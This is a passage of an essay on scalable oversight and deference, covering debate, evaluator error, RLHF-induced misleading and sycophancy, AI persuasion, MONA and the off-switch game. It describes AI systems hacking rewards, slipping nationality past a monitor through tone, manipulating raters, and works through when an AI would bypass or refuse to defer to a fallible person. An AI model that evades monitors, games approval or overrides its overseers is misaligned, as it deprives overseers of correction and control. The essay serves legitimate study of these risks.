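| Gemini right (63.4 items) | 49.3 | 56.5 |
| Total correct | 62.5 | 64.5 |
| Best possible choice between person and Gemini | 76.6 | 71.4 |

With AI help, people got about seven more items right among those Gemini had right, and about five fewer among those it had wrong. A developer who already has Gemini's answers learns nothing from a person who repeats them, so the lost corrections matter more for oversight than the gain in total accuracy. In the extreme case, someone who copied Sonnet's answer every time would raise her accuracy from 62.5 to 65.3 per cent but never correct any of Sonnet's errors.

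A gain of two points may not be worth having, because mistakes in oversight are seldom equally serious. When people judged detailed plans for a household robot, they were correct on 89.7 per cent of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2 per cent with the three answers and 84.9 per cent with the subtasks. With help, they judged the safe plans more accurately but approved more of the unsafe ones, which is the mistake that oversight exists to prevent.

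Offering alternatives did little to prevent this. On the deception questions, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another of its three was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11 per cent of the time. Subtasks could mislead people in a less obvious way. In one item, a user had asked a chatbot whether music has any bad effects, and raters had to choose the better of two replies. The user had preferred the one that ended by asking about a film, and all three unassisted raters chose it too. Gemini divided the task into questions, such as whether the user had mentioned a film (no) and whether the reply contained an irrelevant reference (yes), and answered them. All three raters with this help chose the other reply. Each small answer looked reasonable because none of them could see the earlier conversation, but Gemini's choice of questions had largely determined which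 reply they chose.

Shi and colleagues also collected human and AI answers separately and then chose between them, mostly by comparing how confident each side was. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the result averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. One reason is that an AI can be confidently wrong. On unsafe household tasks, Sonnet sometimes gave the same wrong answer on all five attempts, so one rule discarded 39 correct human answers.

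Raters were not randomly assigned to work with or without help, so differences between them may explain part of the results. The AIs that helped people also had no web search, while the versions used for comparison could search on two of the datasets. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study in the same line of work, is somewhat more favourable. It found that showing people an AI's two best answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by 5.3 points where it was wrong, though the smaller gain was not statistically significant.

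### Evidence without a verdict

A fact-checking study had more success. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (October 2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked people and an AI to check 1,918 sentences that Gemini had written. The AI was right on 87.7 per cent of them, and the majority vote among people on 80.6 per cent. The AI rated each sentence 50 times, and the share of ratings that agreed served as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where it was least confident, the AI was right on only 60.5 per cent, and people on 71.3 per cent. Giving just those sentences to people raised accuracy on the whole set to 89.3 per cent.

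Jain and colleagues then showed people different parts of the AI's work on the difficult sentences. When people saw its reasoning and verdict, they did better where the AI was right and worse where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall. Showing them only search results and quoted passages worked better. Accuracy rose from 71.3 to 79.3 per cent where the AI was right, and did not fall where it was wrong (64.0 per cent, compared with 61.5 without help). Majority votes from people with this evidence brought accuracy on the whole set to 91.3 per cent.

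The study differed from Shi and colleagues' study in two ways that probably matter. The AI's confidence was a good guide to which sentences needed human review, and people could follow a link to check whether a source supported the sentence, but no source can confirm what life as an imperfect copy will be like in 2070. Hiding the AI's verdict also doesn't make its help neutral, since the AI can mislead people through the evidence it selects.

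The benefit didn't last, either. After more practice, the raters' accuracy without help rose from 75.1 to 82.7 per cent. Seeing the evidence then made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and seeing the AI's reasoning, verdict and confidence made their judgements less accurate. A developer who has tested a form of help only once therefore can't safely assume it will keep working.

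### The case for debate

People who see one AI's answer hear only one side, and debate adds an opponent that argues against it. Irving and colleagues hoped that telling a convincing lie would be harder than refuting one. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed in theory that debates can be designed so that the honest side needs only a manageable amount of computing and a dishonest opponent gains no advantage from having vastly more.

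Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2023, people judged better after a debate than after talking to a single adviser, but the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not. When Zachary Kenton and colleagues let weak AI judges see the same material as the debaters in 2024, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the earlier benefit may therefore have come from debaters quoting hidden text, and such quoting helps less when the judge has all the facts but can't weigh them.

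A recent experiment by Carro and colleagues supports debate more strongly. They asked 507 people about little-known scientific and technological developments, choosing participants so that about half began with a false belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued for opposite claims, with three turns of up to 100 words each. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The accuracy of people who instead questioned a single AI adviser, which might be defending either claim, did not change significantly (51.3 to 48.8 per cent).

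An accuracy of 57.6 per cent is still not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, with more weight for the confident ones, raised it to 65.3 per cent. People who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right 74 per cent of the time. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy.

With AI judges, the same debates had less consistent effects. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, though the drop was not statistically significant. Elasky and colleagues offer an explanation based on tests with code and logic puzzles, in which one AI proposed an answer, another could criticise it, and a weaker AI judged. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mostly by stopping the judge from approving wrong answers. There, the critic was better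 than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge treated its claims more as testimony than as something to check. A single critique helped about as much as a longer exchange.

Five combinations are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. But if the same holds for people, debate will help least with the questions that matter most here. A judge can check a critic's claim about a program by running it on the input the critic suggests, but if two AIs disagree about whether a copied mind is conscious, she has no such test and can only decide whose testimony she finds more convincing.

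Debate might also make AI systems more honest during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton and colleagues report that training with debate led to less reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task properly) than ordinary training on AI feedback. Carro and colleagues call this the first evidence of such an effect, though they cite another study in which debaters learned to exploit the judge. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games and found that debate had the highest success rate for a given gap in ability between the overseer and the overseen AI. The success rate fell in all four games as the overseen AI became stronger.

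Amplified oversight has had little testing outside research. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, know of no documented case of a leading AI developer using such methods in production. They worry that the volume of AI work will overwhelm reviewers long before any single piece becomes too hard for an expert to understand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each say that AI already writes at least 75 per cent of their new code.

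### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The example with a million claims assumed that the opponent can find the false premise. Suppose instead that a debater breaks a false conclusion into 1,000 claims, exactly one of which is false, and that neither side could work out which one in a reasonable time. Both know there is a flaw, but the opponent can only guess where it is, and will guess wrong 99.9 per cent of the time. The judge then checks a true claim, and the dishonest debater wins. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument. The judge can't simply side with anyone who says there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a sound argument.

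In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a way round this problem. One debater still breaks the question into smaller claims, but the opponent gives each claim a probability instead of having to name the false one. If one of 1,000 claims is false and nobody can tell which, 99.9 per cent is a fair estimate for each, and the first debater can't show that any particular estimate is wrong. Together the estimates imply that about one claim is false, so the opponent has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw.

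The estimates have to be very accurate, however. If the claims were independent and each had a 99.9 per cent chance of being true, the whole argument would have about a 37 per cent chance of being sound. If each had a 99.99 per cent chance, that would rise to about 90 per cent. People could hardly make such fine estimates themselves, so they would have to rely on the protocol to get honest ones from the AIs.

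*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes that AIs cooperate, instead of competing, to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that a weak judge can check. This should help when they disagree because of a fact or a step in a calculation. But two AIs could agree on every checkable fact about the emulation programme and still disagree about whether an imperfect copy is the same person.

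### When the small questions are also hard

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute challenge the assumption that a single person can judge each small question correctly. Their example is safety research. One plan for making very capable AI safe is to let AI agents do more and more of the research on whether the next AI is safe, and to combine the results into one estimate of the risk. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this estimate could look convincing and be disastrously wrong even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

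Some subtasks need contested judgement too. For example, somebody has to decide how much an experiment on one deliberately flawed model reveals about whether a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Experts may disagree about this, and a mistake could invalidate every conclusion that relies on the experiment. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a task helps whenever the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but say nobody knows how often that is true of safety research.

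Dividing the decision about the emulation programme would make only some of it easier to judge. Engineers could answer some of the resulting questions, such as how often the hardware will fail. Another question, whether the copy's survival counts as the person's survival, would be short but no easier than the original decision. Division can also lose the point of the original task. Shi and colleagues report that it failed completely at detecting deception in the study by Xu and colleagues, because the subtasks covered what a conversation was about but not whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously.

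Even if people judge every part well, someone has to combine the answers, and the errors may be correlated. Suppose ten research papers independently support the conclusion that an AI is safe, each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and the conclusion fails only if all ten are wrong. The chance of that is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, and that assumption has a 10 per cent chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 10 per cent, about a million times higher.

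Bowkis and colleagues expect many shared errors of this kind. Copies of one AI share their training, human reviewers share biases, and papers in one field share methods. In a debate, the parts of an argument are linked by logic, so one false premise is enough to defeat it. Most evidence about the future isn't linked that way, and existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine many uncertain, related judgements. Values can also cause shared errors. An evaluator's view of what makes someone the same person over time could affect her answers to a dozen smaller questions about consent, grief and inheritance. If that view is mistaken, the consistency of her answers will still look like strong support for it.

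Carro and colleagues' results with AI judges fit this worry. When panels of seven discussed a debate, accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent if the judges were a mixture of models, but not if they were all copies of one model. Among the copies, judges in the minority were more likely to give up their answer if it was right than if it was wrong. Variety among judges may therefore help, though it can't remove a mistake that nearly all of them make.

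Human research has many of the same faults. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium, the ether, until later experiments and theory led them to abandon the idea. But an error in judging whether a powerful AI is safe may cause irreversible harm before anyone discovers it. Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI mistakes to be harder to notice than human ones, because the mistakes will be less familiar and reviewers will have more work to check.

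### Testing help without known answers

Researchers could measure accuracy in all these experiments only because they already had the answers. Shi and colleagues used only datasets in which at least 90 per cent of the answers were correct. Even when the question was which chatbot reply was better, they had the original user's stated preference to check against. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing new methods on questions that are easy for experts but hard for everyone else, or on research projects that finished after the AI's training data ends. Such tests would show whether AI help works on difficult questions of fact, but they require either an expert who knows the answer or a finished result, and neither exists for a long-run decision without precedent.

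Jain and colleagues argue that people will keep one advantage however AI develops, because their answers about what people want are by definition more accurate than an AI's. This is a good reason to keep asking people when they have settled preferences. But in a morally underdefined situation, a person may have no settled preference to report, and an AI that helps her reach an answer may be giving her a preference she didn't have before.

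Some testing is still possible. Researchers can check whether a verdict changes with the author of the briefing, and they could similarly have several groups judge the emulation programme, each with help from a different AI. Agreement between the groups would be harder to interpret, because AIs with similar training could lead them all to the same mistake.

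## What happens when an AI searches for plans that people will approve?

In most tests of AI help, researchers choose the items that people judge. But an AI that seeks approval compares many possible plans and proposes the one it predicts people will rate highest. This makes the ratings less reliable, even if the AI isn't trying to mislead anyone, because a plan can rank first by being good or by being overrated.

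### Why the best-rated plan is usually overrated

Suppose that an evaluator's rating of a plan is its true value plus an error,

R = V + E,

where V and E are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Her errors average zero, so she is a fair judge of plans picked at random. Her ratings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 10 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, and the highest of 1,000 averages 3.24. Multiplying by 1.41 gives the rating of the winning plan. Since value and error vary equally, each supplies half of it on average.

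| Plans compared | Rating of the winner | Its true value | Its error | True value of the best plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The wider search still finds a better plan, but it also doubles the evaluator's overestimate. This can mislead the AI when it compares the winning plan with an option it didn't select in the same way. If waiting is known to be worth 3, the AI will prefer the plan rated 4.6, even though that plan is worth only 2.3 on average.

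The evaluator could correct for this by halving every rating if she knew how large her errors were. In practice, her errors will be larger for some plans than for others. Suppose 500 of the plans are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 500 are strange, with errors of standard deviation 2. The best-rated familiar plan scores about 3.4 and is worth 2.7, while the best-rated strange plan scores about 6.8 and is worth 1.4. Searching for high ratings therefore pushes the AI towards the plans that people judge least accurately.

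Averaging many evaluators' ratings removes only their independent errors. If half of the variance in each person's errors comes from a mistake that everyone shares, error will still make up at least a third of the winning plan's rating, however many people rate the plans.

The outcome is much worse when large errors are more common than large differences in value. Under the normal distribution, a plan rated 10 would most likely have a value of about 5 and an error of about 5, because that combination is far more common than an error of 10. If the chance of an error above x instead falls only as 1/x³, one plan in 1,000 is overrated by 10 or more, while a true value above 5 still occurs only once in about 3.5 million plans. A plan rated 10 is then nearly always an ordinary plan with a huge error, and its expected value is about 0.4. The top-rated plan among a million would typically have a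 rating of around 100 and an expected value of about 0.04, hardly better than a plan picked at random.

Ratings of real plans could well have errors like this. The good a plan can do may be limited, but a plan that changes how the evaluator thinks, as Dai fears an AI's arguments might, could get the top rating regardless of its actual value.

One protection is to search less hard. In 2015 Jessica Taylor proposed quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from the better options instead of taking the best one. If it picks from the best-rated tenth of 1,000 plans, it will choose the most overrated plan at most 1 time in 100. But the plan it chooses will usually be less valuable. If rating errors are normally distributed, it will be worth 1.2 on average, compared with 2.3 for the best-rated plan.

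### Misleading answers from human feedback

RLHF could teach a model to exploit its evaluators' errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with one model that answered questions about long stories and another that wrote programs. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer and ten to check a program. After the models were trained with RLHF, evaluators approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of their outputs, depending on the setting, but the outputs were barely more correct.

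Evaluators also accepted more wrong outputs. In one of the two versions of the story task, the share they accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent, and in programming it rose by 18.3 percentage points. The story-task model had learned to invent evidence or quote it selectively. The programming model wrote faulty programs that passed the few simple tests people tend to run.

This evidence now looks much weaker. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code cut the stories so short that the model could not have worked out the answer in 86 to 88 per cent of cases. The reward model didn't see the story at all. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer model in one version of the task, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. Even when they cut the stories short again, the newer model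 didn't learn to exploit the reward, though it learned little else. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or rerun the other settings, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

The faulty experiment may still resemble an unprecedented decision more closely than the corrected experiment does. Its training could not reward the model for being right, and the model learned to sound right. Evaluators can't check forecasts about the brain-emulation programme against its outcome, so their ratings would also depend heavily on how plausible the forecasts sound.

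The evidence is better for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the research. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found that people in an Anthropic dataset tended to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users excessively. In other work from 2025, models endorsed either side of a moral conflict, depending on whose account they were given. A minister who asked such a model about emulation might get her own opinion back and mistake it for independent support.

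An answer can also mislead without containing anything false. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF. The training increased the share of answers with the top rating by 48 per cent, to more than 80 per cent. On the Marketplace test, it also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Checking whether each sentence is true would not expose paltering. Newer models may behave differently.

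### AI against expert persuaders

An AI can also seek approval by trying to change the evaluator's mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader, and rated it again. The figures below are the average shifts in rating, relative to those after a chat about an unrelated topic.

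| Persuader | Shift in agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters after coaching against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, spent about eight paid hours preparing, and could win up to £1,000. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was estimated to be as persuasive as the AI. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48 per cent of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked with a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

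The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it gives. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Across the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Developers could therefore weaken an AI's influence by limiting how much it writes and how fast. But a limited AI would still be as persuasive as a champion debater, and nobody can explain an emulation programme properly in 50-word messages.

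In the fourth experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI raised it by about 21 pence, so the effect extends to donations as well as stated opinions.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This would be reassuring if decisions could be reversed, but temporary persuasion is enough to get an irreversible plan approved.

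These people were giving opinions on policy, not checking a plan for errors, and the AI had been instructed to persuade them. Trained evaluators may be harder to persuade. But an AI trained to win approval might learn to persuade without being told to.

### Turner's argument against aiming at approval

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that it is a mistake to build an AI whose goal is a high rating, however good the evaluator. He compares a mother who makes her son care about working hard at school with one who makes him care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work. The second son has a reason to look for ways to fool his mother, because he gets what he wants even if she is wrong to judge that he worked hard.

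The AI in Turner's argument looks for the evaluator's errors, whereas the AI in the selection example comes across them by chance. The better Turner's AI is at pursuing its goal, the more errors it will find, and it doesn't have to bribe or threaten anyone. Even if its goal is to find a plan that Albert Einstein would rate highly after long thought, it will search for plans that he would still overrate. Turner is about 95 per cent confident that nobody will train an evaluator that can withstand an equally intelligent AI searching for plans, and about 90 per cent confident even if the evaluator is somewhat smarter than the AI.

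He counts approval-directed agents among the designs to avoid, though he thinks the problem should be mild if the agent has only a few simple actions to choose from. If an action can be three paragraphs of English, he expects a smart agent to find paragraphs that exploit the evaluator.

Turner objects to only some uses of ratings. Developers can reward a system during training without making it want the reward, just as a child praised for working may come to like the work. Turner also doesn't claim that the child who values hard work is impossible to fool. Someone else could deceive the child, but the child isn't searching for ways to deceive himself.

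One reader objected that the argument doesn't hold for every evaluator. If an evaluator scores one specified action 1 and everything else 0, a search has no errors to find. Turner accepted this and narrowed his claim to plans that people want but could not have specified themselves, which still covers almost every reason for asking a very capable AI for a plan.

Turner's alternative is to make the AI care about the result itself. This is easiest to understand when people can specify the result, as in his example of an AI that makes diamonds. In a morally underdefined situation, there may be no settled result to care about apart from what people would approve after careful thought. An AI built to care about "a good future" would then need some account of what people mean by that, so their judgement would again be the standard. Turner's argument is therefore a strong warning about how an AI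 should use human judgement, but it doesn't replace that judgement.

### Ratings that an action cannot change

Christiano's design was meant to deal with part of this problem. An action can get a higher rating because the evaluator thinks it is better, or because the action changes the evaluator. He wanted the agent to count only the first. Suppose that a manipulative action would make the evaluator raise all her ratings by 0.2:

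| | Rating if she is not manipulated | Rating if she is |
|---|---|---|
| Honest action | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Manipulative action | 0.6 | 0.8 |

An agent that maximizes the rating it will actually receive compares 0.7 for honesty with 0.8 for manipulation, so it manipulates the evaluator. Christiano's agent compares the two actions within one column, using the ratings the same evaluator would give each. The honest action is rated higher in both columns, so the agent gains nothing by influencing her. This method requires counterfactual ratings, which are ratings of actions the agent never takes.

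The protection can fail if manipulation reverses her ranking. Suppose she would normally rate honesty 0.9 and manipulation 0.1, but would swap the two ratings once manipulated. If the agent expects to manipulate her with probability p, the expected rating of manipulation is 0.1(1 − p) + 0.9p. This is higher than the expected rating of honesty whenever p is above a half, so an agent that thinks it will probably manipulate her will do so. Christiano proposes asking how she would rate an action if it did not happen, so that only her unmanipulated ratings count.

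But the evaluator must still find out what the action is before she can rate it. If the action is to send her a long argument, she has to read it, and reading it may be enough to persuade her. Predicting her rating instead of asking for it doesn't help, because an accurate prediction will include the effect of reading. Counterfactual ratings remove the reward for changing the evaluator by carrying out an action, but not the reward for describing an action persuasively.

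Christiano hoped to limit manipulation by making each action too small to accomplish it alone. An early critic replied that small actions mean little by themselves. An evaluator can't sensibly rate the movement of a robot's foot without knowing where the robot is going. If she asks the agent to explain the whole plan, it again has an opportunity to persuade her.

### Approval one step at a time

MONA, the training method that rewards an action based on an overseer's forecast of its effects rather than the effects themselves, is designed to prevent manipulation that takes several steps to earn reward. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues had a language model rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. They constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's finances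 predicted it 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summary. It made the same income and expenses sound reassuring when the applicant was Welsh and worrying when she was English, and the monitor didn't detect this. With MONA, the model didn't learn to slant its summaries, even though nobody had to detect the slant, because the decision that followed a summary didn't affect its reward.

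MONA works only if the overseer's approval doesn't depend on actual results. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's forecast with the result a fixed copy of the model would achieve, the reward hacking returned. So an overseer can't improve her forecasts by letting the plan run and rewarding what happens, which is how most people would want to check a plan that unfolds over decades.

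Replacing a perfect overseer with a learned one may also make the agent less useful. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used a toy world where an agent should push one box into a hole but can score twice by blocking a camera. Under ordinary training, the agent cheated 91.5 per cent of the time. With perfect approval, it never cheated and did the intended task 99.9 per cent of the time. With the best learned overseer, it still never cheated but did the task only 11.9 per cent of the time. Heath attributes the low completion rate to too little training. The pilot used at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so it can't show whether more training would bring the cheating back.

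MONA does little to prevent persuasion within a single step, of which sycophancy is the standard example. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, argued that a short step gives the agent fewer ways to trick people, and that preparations for a longer deception usually look odd enough to lose some approval. This seems reasonable for code and loans, but a single long proposal could contain as many claims as a conversation in the persuasion study, and each claim could look normal.

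Filan also raised an objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, who pointed out that an overseer imagines the future when she judges a step. Suppose an AI has written the first paragraph of a book. The overseer pictures the finished book selling well and approves, without realising that it will be propaganda for AI. Training that looks only one step ahead would then reward the start of a long bad plan.

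Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm, which is difficult when a decision is irreversible. Engineers could divide the preparations for emulation into thousands of small steps, but somebody eventually has to approve scanning the first person, and later the first million, and shorter steps can't make those approvals harmless.

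### An imagined supervisor

Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to make a case for approval-directed agents that doesn't rely on iterated amplification (the "IDA" of the title), which he thinks will never produce very powerful AI. He starts from a comparison Abram Demski made in 2018. An AI that aims to get a high number from its goal function may rewrite the function, but if it judges plans by its current function, a plan to rewrite it usually scores badly. Similarly, an AI that aims to get a high rating from a human may brainwash her, but if it judges plans by whether she would approve of them now, she would be very unlikely to approve of being brainwashed.

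Byrnes thinks people sometimes judge a plan by imagining how someone they admire would react to it. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise, and he may be sure he could trick Hugh into thinking him honest. But when he considers the trick, he imagines Hugh's reaction to it, and the idea repels him before he acts on it. On this view, wanting approval doesn't always lead to deception, though Byrnes accepts that other motives may outweigh Alex's pride.

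Byrnes leaves open two problems that Demski identified. No person can inspect the billions of plans an AI might consider, so the AI needs a learned substitute for its supervisor, and the substitute may differ from the real person. The supervisor also may not understand the plans. If the AI is considering an unfamiliar branch of physics, even an accurate copy of her judgement can't evaluate the plans any better than she can. Byrnes says he doesn't know whether either problem has a solution and offers no plan for building such an AI. One commenter asked what would correct the AI if the imagined approval drifted away from what is good, since nothing in the real world would.

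The example also depends on how Alex uses the imagined Hugh. Alex thinks of a few plans and drops any that would make him ashamed. If an AI instead compared a million plans to find the one its imagined supervisor liked most, it would face both the selection problem and Turner's objection. This would happen even if the AI never deceived the real supervisor, because an accurate imitation of her would fall for the same bad arguments she would.

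## When should an AI defer to a person who may be wrong?

An AI built to win approval gains from its evaluator's mistakes. Suppose instead that an AI aims at what is good for people, has its own estimate of what that is, and can ask a person before it acts. To defer is to follow the person's decision even when the AI's estimate differs. If the person is often wrong, deferring will sometimes cause harm that the AI could have prevented.

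### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analysed a simple version of this choice. An AI is considering an action whose value to a person, U, it doesn't know for certain. It has three options:

- It can act without asking, which is worth E[U], the average value of the action over everything the AI thinks possible.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
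- It can propose the action and let the person decide, which is worth E[q(U)U], where q(U) is the chance that she permits an action of value U.

Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −20. The expected value of acting is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A person who never errs would permit the action only if it was good, so the expected value of deferring to her is 0.6 × 10 = 6.

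Hadfield-Menell and colleagues consider an AI that can take an action, switch itself off, or defer to a person who can switch it off. They prove that if she stops the AI only when stopping is better, deferring is never worse than the other two options. It is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could be either good or bad, even if it is almost sure that the action is good. The AI has a reason to defer because it is uncertain about what she wants and believes that her choice reflects what she wants. If lightning, rather than the person, might trip the switch, the AI would learn nothing from being switched off and would have no such reason to leave the switch working.

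### How many mistakes are too many?

If the person misjudges good and bad actions equally often, at a rate e, deferring to her is worth

6(1 − e) − 8e = 6 − 14e.

Asking her is better than stopping as long as her error rate e is below about 0.43, so even a rather poor judge is worth asking. If she errs more often, the AI should stop rather than act alone, because acting alone is worth −2 however bad her judgement is.

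Her overall error rate can be misleading, because some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose she wrongly blocks good actions 10 per cent of the time and wrongly permits bad ones 70 per cent of the time. She is wrong in only 34 per cent of cases, but deferring to her is worth 5.4 − 5.6 = −0.2, which is slightly worse than stopping. If an AI has searched for plans that an evaluator will like, most of her mistakes could easily be bad plans that she permits.

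Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a more favourable model, in which large mistakes are rarer than small ones:

q(U) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/s)).

The symbol e is the mathematical constant, and a larger s means a noisier judge. With s = 10, she blocks the good action 27 per cent of the time but permits the bad one only 12 per cent of the time, so deferring is worth 3.4. This model may suit familiar decisions, where a very bad option usually looks bad. But in the phone-plan experiments, people's errors depended on how hard the plans were to compare, even after adjusting for the money at stake. A disastrous plan for brain emulation could be as hard to recognise as a mildly disappointing one.

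Sometimes an AI clearly shouldn't defer. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car shouldn't give an off switch to a toddler it is taking to preschool alone. The child is a poor judge, and the car has little uncertainty about what it should do. People facing an unprecedented decision may judge as badly as the toddler, but there is much less reason to think the AI knows what to do.

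### The case for bypassing the person

An AI that is too optimistic about an action can calculate that it should ignore a fallible person. Suppose a good result is worth 10, a bad result is worth −20, and blocking the action is worth 0. The AI believes the chance of a good result is 80 per cent, and the person who decides whether to allow the action errs 40 per cent of the time. By the AI's estimate, acting is worth 8 − 4 = 4 and deferring is worth 4.8 − 1.6 = 3.2. But if the true chance of a good result is 60 per cent, acting is worth −2 and deferring is worth 0.4.

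Bypassing her therefore gains 0.8 if the AI's odds are right and loses 2.4 if they are wrong. If those are the only two possibilities, bypassing her is better on average only when the AI's odds have more than a 75 per cent chance of being right. An AI that understood its own fallibility would already have allowed for this. But if its mistake is in how it reasons about its odds, more of the same reasoning may not reveal it.

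The surer the AI is, the fewer human errors it will tolerate. With the same payoffs, an AI that is 80 per cent sure of a good result will bypass anyone who errs more than a third of the time, and one that is 99 per cent sure will bypass anyone who errs more than about 2 per cent of the time. Designers could make the AI less sure of everything, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that needless uncertainty makes it less useful.

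Neth (2025) shows in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* that a small amount of human error can be enough to stop an AI deferring to a person. In one example, a personal assistant AI is considering whether to book an expensive hotel for a woman. It thinks that the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40, while asking her and following her answer would have an expected value of 40.5 if her answers were always right. If more than about 1.2 per cent of her answers are misleading, the AI expects to do better by booking without asking. Her answers might mislead it because of a bad connection, a lie or self-deception. Human error also matters in *Human Control* (2023), which proves that an AI that learns people's preferences will shut down when asked, provided that several conditions hold, including that people never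 ask needlessly.

Neth also points out that an AI can learn from a person without obeying her. Suppose the person who errs 40 per cent of the time forbids the action. The AI that was 80 per cent sure of a good result lowers its confidence to 73 per cent but still expects to gain 1.8 by acting, so it goes ahead. An AI that started with the correct 60 per cent would drop to 50 per cent, expect to lose 5 by acting, and stop.

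Whether people can stop the AI therefore depends on the beliefs it starts with. This undermines much of the appeal of the off-switch game, which seemed to let designers avoid specifying human preferences correctly in advance. Neth uses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an AI considers a plan against climate change that would turn the sky permanently orange. If the AI is confident enough in the plan and doubts people's answers, it may carry out the plan without asking. Neth adds that some AIs might even avoid learning what people think, such as an AI that gives extra weight to the worst case and avoids evidence because it could be misleading.

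### When the AI misunderstands what people want

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should sometimes disobey. In their model, a person who sometimes makes mistakes gives a robot a series of orders. The robot uses the orders to infer what she cares about, then does whatever seems best for her. If its model of her is correct, the ideal version of this robot does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and better if she isn't perfectly rational. As it learns, it comes to obey only her correct orders.

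The result changes when the robot's model leaves out things the person cares about. In simulations, such a robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. For example, if someone forbids the emulation programme because the copies would no longer grieve, an AI whose model of human values leaves out grief may treat her decision as a mistake, although she has noticed something the model can't represent. Including irrelevant things in the model was much safer in the simulations, since the robot obeyed more and still ended up outperforming a blindly obedient one.

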